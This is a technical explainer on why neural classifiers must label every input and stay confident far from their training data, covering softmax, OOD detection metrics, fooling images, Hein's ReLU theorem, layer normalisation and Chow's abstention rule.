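# Out-of-distribution inputs and classifiers that must label everything they are given

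## Why a classifier must answer every input

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories, or classes. A digit classifier takes an image and returns a number from 0 to 9; a spam filter takes an email and returns "spam" or "not spam". Developers choose the classes in advance, gather examples labeled with the correct class, and adjust the program until its answers match the labels. Most image and text classifiers today are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers. Training is the automatic search for good values of those numbers.

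A classifier may have only ten classes, or two, but it accepts any input in the right format. A digit classifier given a photograph of a shoe, shrunk to the size of a digit image, returns a digit. Developers mostly set this problem aside while they build, and assume that the K classes in the training set are the only ones that will turn up in use. *Out-of-distribution II*, a tutorial from the Royal Bank of Canada's research institute, RBC Borealis, calls this the closed-world assumption and describes it as almost inevitable that a deployed system will meet something else. Two overlapping lines of research deal with that case. Open-set recognition adds "a class I have not seen" to the possible answers, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to spot inputs that come from a different source than the training data.

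### A function with no blank answers

A classifier with K labels is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{1, \dots, K\}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ contains every possible input of the right format. A function has a value at every point of its domain, so the classifier assigns one of the K labels to every input in $\mathcal{X}$ unless someone adds a way to decline.

The input space $\mathcal{X}$ contains far more than the inputs the task is about. The standard toy example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* for some of the tests that shaped this field. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel takes one of 256 shades of grey, so there are $256^{784}$ possible images, or about $10^{1888}$. The training set has 60,000. Nearly all of the rest look like television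 static, but the classifier still assigns each one a digit. Since there are only ten digits, it must assign at least one of them to more than $10^{1887}$ images.

Training does nothing about these. It picks the function that makes the average error on the n training examples small:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $\ell$ is a penalty for answering $f(x_i)$ when the correct label is $y_i$. This average estimates the expected error $R(f)$ over the training distribution P, the process that produced the examples. Now take a second function $g$ that agrees with $f$ on every input P can produce and disagrees with it everywhere else. Then $R(g) = R(f)$. The two functions also have the same training error and the same error on a held-out test, because the training and test images all come from P, so neither error gives a reason to prefer one function over the other.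 A digit classifier's 99% test accuracy measures its accuracy only on digits, so it can't be used to predict how the classifier will label a shoe.

The network's form and the details of its training determine its answer for the shoe, but only as a side effect of fitting the digits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that there is little reason to expect such an answer to be sensible, even when the input looks very different from the training data. A network that separates cats from dogs needs only the features on which cats and dogs differ. If an airplane shares some of those features with one of the two animals, the network may label it as that animal with high confidence, although an airplane looks like neither. A network could easily learn to tell airplanes from pets, but training on cats and dogs does not reward it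 for doing so.

RBC Borealis gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into jungle, desert and snow. It can do this well by keeping only the average colour (green, yellow or white) and discarding the rest of the image. Such a network would represent a white house the same way as a snowfield, so no later check on its internal state could tell them apart.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar error in a real system, though one that writes radiology reports instead of picking from a short list. When its developers gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray containing an apple, it identified the apple as a breast prosthesis or implant. The report calls the error reasonable, because the two objects can look similar on an X-ray, and concedes that no confidence signal can fully remove errors of this kind.

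### Logits, softmax and the missing level

A neural classifier reaches its label in three steps. It computes K numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class, which the field calls logits; a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits into K positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

People treat these as class probabilities. The last step, the argmax, returns the class with the largest probability. That probability is the classifier's confidence.

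Softmax converts logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For three classes with logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 58.3, so the first class gets 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. The logits (-6, -9, -10) are all far below zero, and one might read them as a sign that the input fits none of the classes, though it fits the first least badly. Their exponentials are about 0.00248, 0.00012 and 0.00005, but softmax divides by their equally tiny sum, so the first class gets 0.936 again. The second set of logits is the first with 10 subtracted from every entry. Adding any constant c to all the logits multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. Softmax therefore depends only on the differences between logits, and its output discards anything their overall level might have shown about an input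 that fits no class.

The usual training penalty is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities, so it doesn't change the penalty either. Training therefore never directly teaches the network to lower all its logits for a strange input. Some networks may do so anyway, and researchers have built detection methods on the raw logits for that reason. But this would be a by-product of training, so the overall level of the logits isn't necessarily a reliable warning.

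The sum-to-one rule also sets a minimum confidence. With K classes, the largest probability cannot fall below 1/K, so a yes/no classifier is always at least 50% confident. In practice, confidence is well above this minimum. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image and text together, on yes/no questions about medical images. When a plain black square replaced the image, mean confidence in the chosen answer was still about 0.79, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 48.7% to 30.4%. Without the evidence they needed, the models fell back on a default answer that could be mistaken for a finding.

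### Relevant and in-distribution

So some inputs should get no label. The literature mostly identifies them by origin. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and OOD if it comes from any other. Users of a classifier usually care instead about whether an input is relevant, meaning that one of the classifier's classes is a correct answer for it.

The two properties often go together, which makes them easy to confuse. They separate when the look of an input changes and its label does not. Li and colleagues use the standard names for the two ways data can move away from the training set. A covariate shift leaves the labels valid: typed characters in place of handwritten ones, say, or cartoons in place of photographs. A semantic shift brings in things that belong to no known class, and there the model has no correct label to reach. Within semantic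 shift, researchers also speak of near OOD data, which resemble the training data, and far OOD data, which plainly differ from them. For a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs:

| Input | Correct answer among the classes | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| New photograph of a cat | cat | none |
| Cartoon cat | cat | covariate |
| Photograph of a wolf | none | semantic, near |
| Photograph of an airplane | none | semantic, far |
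| Static | none | semantic, far |

The cartoon cat is OOD but relevant, so a system that rejects every OOD input will reject it. Relevance depends on what the labels mean. If the developers intended "dog" to cover every canine, the wolf is relevant, even with the same network and training data.

Each row also has medical examples. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses scans of stained tissue. Different scanners and stains change a slide's colours but not its diagnosis, which is covariate shift. For a model of prostate cancer, healthy colon tissue is far OOD, while a different type of prostate cancer is near OOD and much harder to catch.

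An input can also be in-distribution and irrelevant, if the training data contain things that none of the labels describe. *A novel rotation and scale-invariant deep learning framework leveraging conical transformers* (2025) presents a classifier that distinguishes two tumours, meningioma and solitary fibrous tumour, and reports that tumour typically fills 80–90% of each training slide. A patch from the rest of the slide is in-distribution, but neither label is true of it. The paper also warns that a patient with a different tumour will still be given one of the two labels, and says that a version for clinical use should have a "neither" category.

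*CanID*, a 2025 system that diagnoses childhood cancers from gene activity, shows how much the distinction matters for reading results. It leaves a sample unclassified when its score is too low. Its developers tested it on 202 samples from 97 rare subtypes that were absent from training, and it left 105 of them (52%) unclassified, against 6 of 181 ordinary test samples. The other 48% were not all missed detections, because some of the rare subtypes were subclasses of a class the system knew. Labelling ganglioneuroblastoma as neuroblastoma, for example, is coarse but fair. Other subtypes were assigned to classes that perhaps shared a cell of origin with them, which is a weaker justification. Whether 52% is too low or too high depends on how many of the 202 samples were relevant, which a count of OOD samples cannot show.

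### Scoring a gate

This report uses "gate" for anything that decides whether to classify an input or reject it as irrelevant. Nearly every gate computes a numerical score $s(x)$ for the input $x$ and accepts the input if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. The score may come from the classifier itself (its confidence is the simplest choice) or from a separate model. Raising the threshold rejects more irrelevant inputs but also more relevant ones, so a gate has no single error rate. Researchers instead compare gates using two summary numbers.

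Here are ten invented scores from a gate in front of the cat and dog classifier, in order:

| Score | Input | Relevant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | cat photograph | yes |
| 0.97 | dog photograph | yes |
| 0.96 | wolf | no |
| 0.94 | dog photograph | yes |
| 0.90 | cat photograph | yes |
| 0.81 | airplane | no |
| 0.70 | teapot | no |
| 0.62 | cartoon cat | yes |
| 0.55 | static | no |
| 0.40 | page of text | no |

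The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random relevant input scores higher than a random irrelevant one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect gate gives 1. Five relevant and five irrelevant inputs make 25 pairs. The photographs at 0.99 and 0.97 each score higher than all five irrelevant inputs, those at 0.94 and 0.90 score higher than all but the wolf, and the cartoon cat scores higher than only the static and the page of text. The relevant input therefore scores higher in 5 + 5 + 4 + 4 + 2 = 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 20/25 = 0.80.

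FPR@95 (the false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of irrelevant inputs that get through when the threshold accepts 95% of the relevant ones. With five relevant inputs, 95% means all of them, so the threshold has to drop below the cartoon cat's score of 0.62. The wolf, the airplane and the teapot then also get through, so FPR@95 is 60%. A gate can have a respectable AUROC and still let through so many irrelevant inputs that few people would want to use it.

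Now suppose the tester counts the cartoon cat as something to reject, because it is OOD. The scores are the same, but the test now compares four in-distribution photographs with six OOD inputs. The photographs score higher in 22 of the 24 pairs, for an AUROC of 0.92. With the threshold just below 0.90, the wolf is the only OOD input accepted, and FPR@95 falls to 17%, though the gate itself has not improved. Published tests generally compare in-distribution with OOD inputs in this way, and their figures measure relevance only where the OOD set contains nothing that a known class describes correctly.

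AUROC also measures only how inputs rank by score. Hendrycks and Gimpel got an AUROC of 0.90 for separating MNIST digits from random noise, even though their classifier's mean confidence on the noise was 91%, because the digits tended to score even higher. They also caution that AUROC is not ideal when one kind of input greatly outnumbers the other. With the threshold at 0.60, the toy gate accepts every relevant input and 60% of the irrelevant ones. If half of 1,000 inputs are irrelevant, 300 of the 800 it accepts are irrelevant. If only 10 of the 1,000 are irrelevant, the figure is 6 of 996.

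Li and colleagues trained a network on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. Their gate scored each image by how far its features lay from those of the training classes. It achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the dogs' features lay close to those of the cats.

### A forced answer in a hospital

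An app in use at Eulji University Hospital in South Korea detects pressure ulcers (bedsores) in photographs and assigns each one a stage from 1 to 4. If the detector mistakenly marks a patch of healthy skin, the stage classifier must still assign it one of those four stages. In *A Candidate Verification Gate for Reducing False-Positive Staging in a Pressure Ulcer*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2026) ran the system on 1,138 images of normal skin, and it assigned an ulcer stage to 269 of them (23.6%). Adding a gate between the detector and the classifier cut that to 54 (4.7%). In a separate set of ulcer photographs, the gate wrongly rejected one of 107 detected ulcers. The test was retrospective, partly used photographs from the detector's training data, and measured wrong outputs but not harm to patients. The gate was trained to reject healthy skin and red or round objects such as tomatoes and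 balloons. When the detector marked wounds that were not pressure ulcers, the gate passed 122 of 147 to the classifier.

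## Why networks stay confident far from their training data

A ten-class classifier must label every input, but its softmax confidence in that label can be as low as 10%. If networks were that unsure about static and other irrelevant inputs, a simple threshold would reject them. In practice, their confidence on such inputs is often 80% or more. Researchers first documented this with noise and computer-generated patterns. A later theorem explains part of it by showing that, in one common type of network, confidence approaches 100% along almost every direction leading away from the data.

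### Noise and fooling images

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) mainly studied inputs changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels them. An appendix to their paper, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, covers "rubbish class" examples, which are inputs that a person would put in none of the categories. For the MNIST digit task, they generated 10,000 noise images, drawing each image's 784 pixel values independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They counted an error whenever a classifier gave any digit a probability above 0.5.

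A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, made this error on 98.35% of the noise images, with an average confidence of 92.8% on the errors. Replacing the softmax with a separate yes/no output for each digit, so that the probabilities no longer had to sum to one, lowered the error rate to 68%, so the sum-to-one rule accounts for only part of the problem. Depth isn't necessary for the error either, since softmax regression, which has no hidden layers, made it on 59.8% of the images, with an average confidence of 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a convolutional maxout network made the error on 93.4% of 1,000 noise images.

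The errors were unevenly spread across the classes. The MNIST network labeled 45.3% of its errors as 5s and none as 8s, and the CIFAR-10 network labeled about half of its errors as frogs and none as airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues could still get the airplane label by calculating which pixel changes would raise its probability and moving the noise one step in that direction. This worked 24.7% of the time for airplanes, the hardest class, and 75.3% of the time on average over the ten classes. They could also train a maxout network to make no errors on plain Gaussian noise, but adding one such step to the noise still caused errors.

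Gaussian noise is a slightly unfair test. On the 0-to-1 pixel scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel use for MNIST, about two thirds of the values from a standard normal distribution are out of range, including the half that are negative, and no camera produces such an image. They also tried more natural inputs. Their digit classifier's mean confidence was 92% on typeset characters from notMNIST, slightly higher than its 91% on Gaussian noise. Their CIFAR-100 network, which has 100 classes and so could have confidence as low as 1%, averaged 77% on Gaussian noise.

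*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) describes a search for images that would fool particular networks. The networks were LeNet, which classifies MNIST digits, and AlexNet, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An evolutionary algorithm started from random images, mutated them, and kept the image that had so far received the highest confidence for each class. One version mutated pixels independently and produced images that looked like static. The other mutated a small function that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produced regular patterns with symmetry and repetition.

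Within 50 generations, every run produced unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across classes was only 21.59%, although 45 classes had an image at 99% or more. With regular patterns, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to AlexNet's confidence on natural photographs.

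The search by Nguyen and colleagues mostly produced the features that set a class apart from the others, such as red stitching on white for a baseball, rather than the recognisable pictures they had hoped for. Many of the images repeated one feature, and erasing some of the copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly. The extra copies had been adding to the evidence for the class, even though no real object has so many.

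Some of these images also fooled other networks. AlexNet gave 20.7% of the images evolved for GoogLeNet the same label as GoogLeNet did, and with 1,000 classes, such agreement would rarely happen by chance. Retraining had mixed results. Nguyen and colleagues added a "fooling image" class to LeNet and repeated the cycle of search and retraining 15 times, but the search still found new images that LeNet labeled with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, a single round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspect retraining worked better for AlexNet because artificial patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

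One possible explanation is that a classifier divides the whole input space among its classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part that real examples occupy. A point in that region far from any boundary gets high confidence even if it resembles no example. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly argued that networks are built from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train, and that a linear function takes more extreme values as its input moves away from the data.

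### Following a ray away from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, computes $\max(0, t)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each layer of a ReLU network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of offsets and, except in the last layer, applies the ReLU to every entry. The last layer outputs the logits.

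For any particular input, each ReLU is either on (passing its number through) or off (outputting zero). If we hold this pattern of ons and offs fixed, every layer is an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant, and a chain of affine maps is again affine. So among all inputs that share a pattern, the logits are

$$f(x) = Vx + a$$

for some fixed matrix $V$ and vector $a$. A network with N hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the input space splits into finitely many regions with one affine formula each. Each region is also convex. Whether a given unit is on depends on the sign of an affine function of $x$, so a region is the set of points that satisfy N linear inequalities, and a straight line between two such points never leaves the set. Convolutions, skip connections and average pooling are linear, so they change nothing here, and max pooling only adds more regions.

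As the scale $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves along a ray through the input $x$. The ray cannot re-enter a region it has left, because each region is convex and would have to contain the whole segment in between. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the ray stays in one region.

In that last region, let $v_k$ be the row of $V$ that belongs to class $k$. The logit of class $k$ along the ray is

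$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \langle v_k, x \rangle + a_k,$$

which is a straight line in $\alpha$ with slope $\langle v_k, x \rangle$. Let $k^*$ be the class with the steepest slope. Two classes with different rows tie only if $x$ lies exactly on the plane where $\langle v_l - v_m, x \rangle = 0$, and these planes have zero volume, so for almost every $x$ there is a single winner. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{f_{k^*}}$ gives its probability:

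$$p_{k^*}(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k^*} e^{\alpha \langle v_l - v_{k^*},\, x \rangle + a_l - a_{k^*}}}$$

Every $\langle v_l - v_{k^*}, x \rangle$ is negative, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to 1.

For example, a toy network might have one input $x$, two hidden units $h_1 = \max(0, x)$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x - 0.5)$, and two logits, $f_1 = 0.3h_1 - 0.2h_2 - 0.1$ and $f_2 = 0$. Once $x$ passes 0.5, both units are on and the gap between the logits is $0.1x$. Scaling the input up from $x = 1$ by a factor $\alpha$ makes the gap $0.1\alpha$ and the confidence in the first class $1/(1 + e^{-0.1\alpha})$, which rises from 0.525 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.731 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.999 at $\alpha = 70$.

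The same network also shows a case the theorem doesn't cover. For negative $x$ both units are off and the gap stays at -0.1, so the confidence in the second class is 0.525 however far out we go. The theorem assumes that the rows of $V$ differ, but here both are zero. Hein and colleagues consider this assumption very weak, and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating it unless its output is constant.

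Hein's proof doesn't depend on the training data, so the theorem holds even for a badly trained network or one with random weights, provided the rows differ. The theorem depends only on the last region, so the regions near the data can be small. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions usually lie in different regions, with more boundaries along the adversarial direction than along a random one. This counts against Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples, which concerns small changes near the data, but it doesn't affect Hein's theorem.

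The theorem applies to inputs far from the training data, whether or not they belong to one of the classes. Multiplying an image by $\alpha$ raises its brightness and contrast. If $x$ is a handwritten 7, then $\alpha x$ is arguably still a 7, and near-total confidence in "7" would be fine. But the network also becomes almost certain of some label when $x$ is an image of static.

### How far out is far?

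The theorem guarantees that a large enough $\alpha$ exists but doesn't specify how large it must be. Hein and colleagues measured this on uniform random noise. They found the smallest $\alpha \geq 1$ at which the network reached 99.9% confidence on the scaled noise, and recorded the median over 10,000 trials. Most of the scaled inputs were no longer valid images, because some pixels exceeded the maximum of 1. They therefore also projected the inputs back into the valid range by setting every pixel above 1 to 1, and counted how many still got more than 95% confidence. They repeated both measurements on networks trained to be unsure about noise.

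| Training data | Median α, ordinary training | Over 95% after projection | Median α, trained against noise | Over 95% after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 0.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 28.1 | 99.9% | 49.8 | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% | 45.3 | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 9.9 | 0.0% |

For the MNIST network, "far away" is close, since half of the noise images needed scaling by no more than 1.5. The special training helped greatly on MNIST but, as the theorem predicts, did not remove the effect on any dataset. Hein and colleagues describe the required scale as significantly higher after this training, but their table shows the same median for CIFAR-100, 9.9, with and without it.

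The projected images are the more worrying result because a real system could receive them. The theorem doesn't cover them, since projection moves a point off the ray and valid images can't be arbitrarily far from the training data. Projection also changes how the noise looks. With uniform noise and $\alpha = 8.1$, it sets every value above about 0.12 to the maximum. That is 88% of the values, so a typical projected CIFAR-10 image is mostly white with dark or coloured specks. The high confidence on these images was found in experiments on four networks, and it might not carry over to other kinds of noise.

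### Why a temperature or a threshold does not help

Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant $T$ before the softmax. Developers use it to bring confidence closer to actual accuracy. A $T$ above 1 makes a classifier less confident on all inputs, including ordinary relevant ones. In the toy network, $T = 10$ shrinks the logit gap from $0.1\alpha$ to $0.01\alpha$. Confidence at $\alpha = 70$ drops from 0.999 to 0.668, but it reaches 0.999 again at $\alpha = 700$. Any fixed $T$ above 1 moves the overconfident area outwards by a factor of about $T$, and confidence still approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

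A confidence threshold fails for the same reason. For any threshold below 1, the confidence along almost every ray eventually rises above it and stays there. A threshold of 0.999 rejects many real digits and still accepts noise that is bright enough.

Hein and colleagues conclude that methods that use the classifier's output cannot identify inputs far from the training data. I think this is right for the softmax probabilities but too strong for the logits.

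In the proof, the gap between the top two logits grows without limit, so a gate that also rejected inputs with unusually large gaps would catch any point far enough along the ray. It would catch little of the noise at ordinary brightness, where the gaps can be the same size as those for real digits.

### Networks whose confidence levels off or falls

Other kinds of classifier behave differently. A radial basis function (RBF) network computes its logits from distances to the training examples $x_1, \dots, x_N$:

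$$f_k(x) = \sum_{l=1}^{N} c_{kl}\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$$

Each example contributes a bump that fades with distance, at a rate set by $\gamma$. Far from all the examples every logit is close to zero, and softmax turns K equal logits into K probabilities of 1/K. Hein and colleagues' second theorem puts a number on "far". Let $r$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest training example, and let $A$ be the largest value, over pairs of classes, of the summed differences $\sum_l |c_{jl} - c_{kl}|$. No two logits can then differ by more than $A e^{-\gamma r^2}$, and every class probability lies within $\epsilon$ of 1/K whenever

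$$r^2 \geq \frac{1}{\gamma} \log\left(\frac{A}{\log(1 + K\epsilon)}\right).$$

With ten classes, $\gamma = 1$ and $A = 100$, a distance of 2.64 is enough to put all ten probabilities between 0.09 and 0.11.

This matches the results of Goodfellow and colleagues, whose RBF network made no errors on the Gaussian noise. But they found that RBF units handle ordinary variation in the inputs badly, and that deeper networks of this type were hard to train. Later distance-based designs try to avoid these problems. An RBF network also loses confidence on relevant inputs that are far enough from its training examples, so it could be no more confident about a cartoon cat than about static.

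Another approach keeps the ReLU network but changes how it makes predictions. Kristiadi and colleagues (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the single set of trained weights with a Gaussian distribution over weights and average the predictions. Far from the data, the typical logit still grows in proportion to $\alpha$, but so does the spread of logits across draws of the weights. The two growth rates cancel, and confidence levels off below 1. Not every layer needs a distribution over its weights. The limit may still be high. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that in the two-class case it is some constant below 1, not necessarily the ideal 0.5.

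### Bounded images and newer networks

Hein's first theorem assumes an unbounded input space and a network made of piecewise affine parts. Images don't meet the first condition, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge. With pixels between 0 and 1, no MNIST image is further than 28 (the square root of 784) from the all-black image. Whether confidence gets close to 1 within that distance depends on the network's slopes, so it has to be tested by experiment. Sensor readings and laboratory measurements may not be bounded.

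Many current networks break the second condition too, some by using smooth activation functions such as GELU instead of ReLU. GELU has no sharp corner, so the network no longer splits into exactly affine regions. But GELU nearly matches ReLU far from zero, where it is almost equal to its input on the positive side and almost zero on the negative side. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier used GELU and still assigned 91% confidence to noise.

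Normalisation makes more of a difference, though it depends on the type. Batch normalisation, at test time, rescales each value with constants stored from training. That is another affine map, and the theorem still applies. Layer normalisation recalculates the scale for every input: it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the values entering such a layer far along a ray are $\alpha u + w$, for fixed vectors $u$ and $w$. For large $\alpha$ the standard deviation is also proportional to $\alpha$, so the scale cancels, and the result settles at

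$$\frac{u - \text{mean}(u)}{\text{std}(u)},$$

provided the entries of $u$ are not all equal. The later layers then receive an almost constant input, so the logits stop growing and confidence settles below 1.

In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) prove a stronger version for infinitely wide networks that predict a single number. Without layer normalisation, there is always some training set for which the average prediction over random starting weights grows without bound. With one layer normalisation anywhere in the network, that average stays bounded for every training set and every input. They extend the result to almost all popular activation functions and, if the network begins with a linear layer followed by layer normalisation, to architectures that include attention, the operation at the core of transformers. The guarantee depends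 on the training process, because they also show that some weights fit the training data equally well but make the outputs arbitrarily large despite the normalisation.

Small real networks behaved as the theory predicts. When trained on one-dimensional curves, networks without layer normalisation continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the predictions of networks with it flattened out. Ziomek and colleagues also trained networks on small proteins and tested them on larger ones. The predictions explained 50% of the variance with layer normalisation and 31% without it.

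A classifier with bounded logits can still be overconfident. If all ten of its logits stay between -5 and 5, its confidence can be as high as $1/(1 + 9e^{-10})$, or 99.96%. Layer normalisation therefore prevents confidence from converging to 1 far from the training data, but it does not make the network unsure about static. Ziomek and colleagues did not measure classification confidence.

The best evidence that networks do become less sure comes from Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. They trained image and text networks, including a transformer, on eight datasets and tested them on increasingly unfamiliar inputs. They measured unfamiliarity by how easily a small model could learn to tell the test data from the training data. The more unfamiliar the inputs were, the closer the predictions came to what they call the optimal constant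 solution, the best prediction a network can make if it ignores its input. For a classifier, this is the share of each class in the training data, or 10% each for ten balanced classes.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" traces the near-constant outputs that networks often give on unfamiliar inputs to the later layers. Training tunes the weight matrices to a few directions that matter for the training data. Unfamiliar inputs line up less well with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the bias terms, which are the same for every input, determine most of the output. In the paper's experiments, the bias terms alone gave roughly the optimal constant solution, which is the single prediction that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored.

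The two results can both be true. Hein's theorem lets the input grow without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues' theory covers inputs of length at most 1, and their experiments mostly used rotated, noisy or redrawn images at ordinary brightness. A network that loses confidence as an image gets stranger can become confident again as the image gets brighter. Kang and colleagues also report exceptions, such as adversarial inputs, and say they cannot yet predict when the pattern they found will hold.

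The test inputs were also mostly ones the classifier was meant to handle, such as rotated digits and sketches of objects, because the experiments were on covariate shift. A gate that relied on this drop in confidence would reject many of these inputs.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) accepts these findings as a counterexample to the claim that networks' outputs diverge far from their training data, and limits that claim to networks that predict unbounded numbers and have no normalisation. It adds that falling back on a constant is in some respects more dangerous than diverging, because people are less likely to question a plausible average value than an absurd one. A classifier's constant output at least shows low confidence when the classes are balanced, but not when they are unbalanced. If 95% of the scans in a training set are healthy, a network that ignores its input and returns the class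 proportions will label a picture of static as healthy with 95% confidence.

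## Abstaining when unsure, and why that is a different question

The simplest gate abstains whenever the classifier's confidence is low. Networks can be very confident about noise, so this gate will let a lot of it through, but it might still catch other irrelevant inputs. The theory behind it comes from C. K. Chow, who worked out in 1970 when a classifier should abstain. No other rule does better under his assumptions, one of which is that every input belongs to one of the classes.

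### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing, and abstaining costs $d$, which might be the price of asking a doctor to look at a scan. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that class $k$ is correct for the input $x$. Answering with the most probable class has an expected cost of $1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, so abstaining is cheaper when

$$\max_k p_k(x) < 1 - d.$$

With $d = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.9. If a blurred photograph shows a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3, labelling it a cat has an expected loss of 0.3 and abstaining has a loss of 0.1, so the classifier should abstain. A two-class classifier never abstains if $d$ is 0.5 or more, because its top probability is never below 0.5.

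Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* that this approach is optimal if developers know the joint distribution of inputs and labels. They don't, so they use softmax probabilities in place of the true ones and choose a threshold on held-out examples. If they can't quantify how bad it is to abstain, they may instead fix the accuracy they want on accepted inputs and accept as many inputs as they can, or fix the share of inputs to accept, known as coverage, and maximise accuracy on those.

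Kashani Motlagh and colleagues propose a different criterion, that the classifier should do no better than a coin toss on the inputs it rejects. To meet it, they learn a separate threshold for each class. In one of their artificial datasets, two classes overlap completely, so the right decision is to reject every point. A fixed threshold of 0.5 rejected none of them, while the learned thresholds rejected 90.5%, averaged over ten runs. Abstention works well here because the uncertainty is the kind the theory describes, where every point belongs to one of two classes and nothing in the input shows which.

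Suppose the cat and dog classifier labels an airplane "dog" with a confidence of 0.98. With $d = 0.1$, Chow's rule accepts this answer because the confidence implies an expected loss of only 0.02. The actual loss is 1, because neither label could be right. The rule would abstain only if $d$ were below 0.02, and it would then also abstain on many ordinary cats and dogs.

The missing quantity is easy to write down. Let $r(x)$ be the probability that $x$ is relevant, and let $p_k(x)$ now mean the probability of class $k$ if it is. The top class is then correct with probability $r(x) \max_k p_k(x)$, and the classifier should abstain when

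$$r(x) \, \max_k p_k(x) < 1 - d.$$

Chow's rule is the special case where $r(x) = 1$ for every input. Suppose that 1,000 inputs each get a well-calibrated 0.98 for "dog", but 200 of them are irrelevant. The classifier will mislabel about 16 of the 800 relevant inputs and all 200 irrelevant ones, for a total loss of about 216. The expected loss under Chow's rule is 20, and abstaining on all 1,000 would have given a loss of 100. At this confidence, answering is worthwhile only if at least 92% of such inputs are relevant.

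*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) defines its problem in the same two parts. The model must return class probabilities that hold if the input belongs to a known class, and a separate score for whether it does. Softmax supplies only the class probabilities. Much of the literature on abstaining does not separate the two parts. *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks* (Hasan, Abdar and colleagues, 2023) justifies the reject option both by overlapping classes and by new inputs far from the training data, although it describes OOD detection as a slightly different field.

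### Scores computed from a trained classifier

Researchers have tried to get the missing score out of the classifier itself. This is cheap, since it needs no retraining, and there are several candidates. The oldest is the confidence, which the field calls the maximum softmax probability (MSP):

$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016 using a classifier's maximum softmax probability to detect both its own mistakes and OOD inputs. It did both fairly well. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 0.93 for separating correct answers from mistakes and 0.95 for separating test images from photographs of scenes. But a difficult photograph of a cat and a picture of a kitchen can get the same low score, so the score can't be used to tell them apart.

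The maximum logit skips the softmax, and the energy score adds up the support for all the classes (the "energy" proper is its negative):

$$s_{\text{logit}}(x) = \max_k z_k, \qquad s_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Taking the logarithm of the MSP shows how the three scores are related: $s_{\text{energy}} = s_{\text{logit}} - \log s_{\text{MSP}}$. For a given top logit, the energy score is therefore higher when the classifier gives more probability to the other classes, while the MSP is lower.

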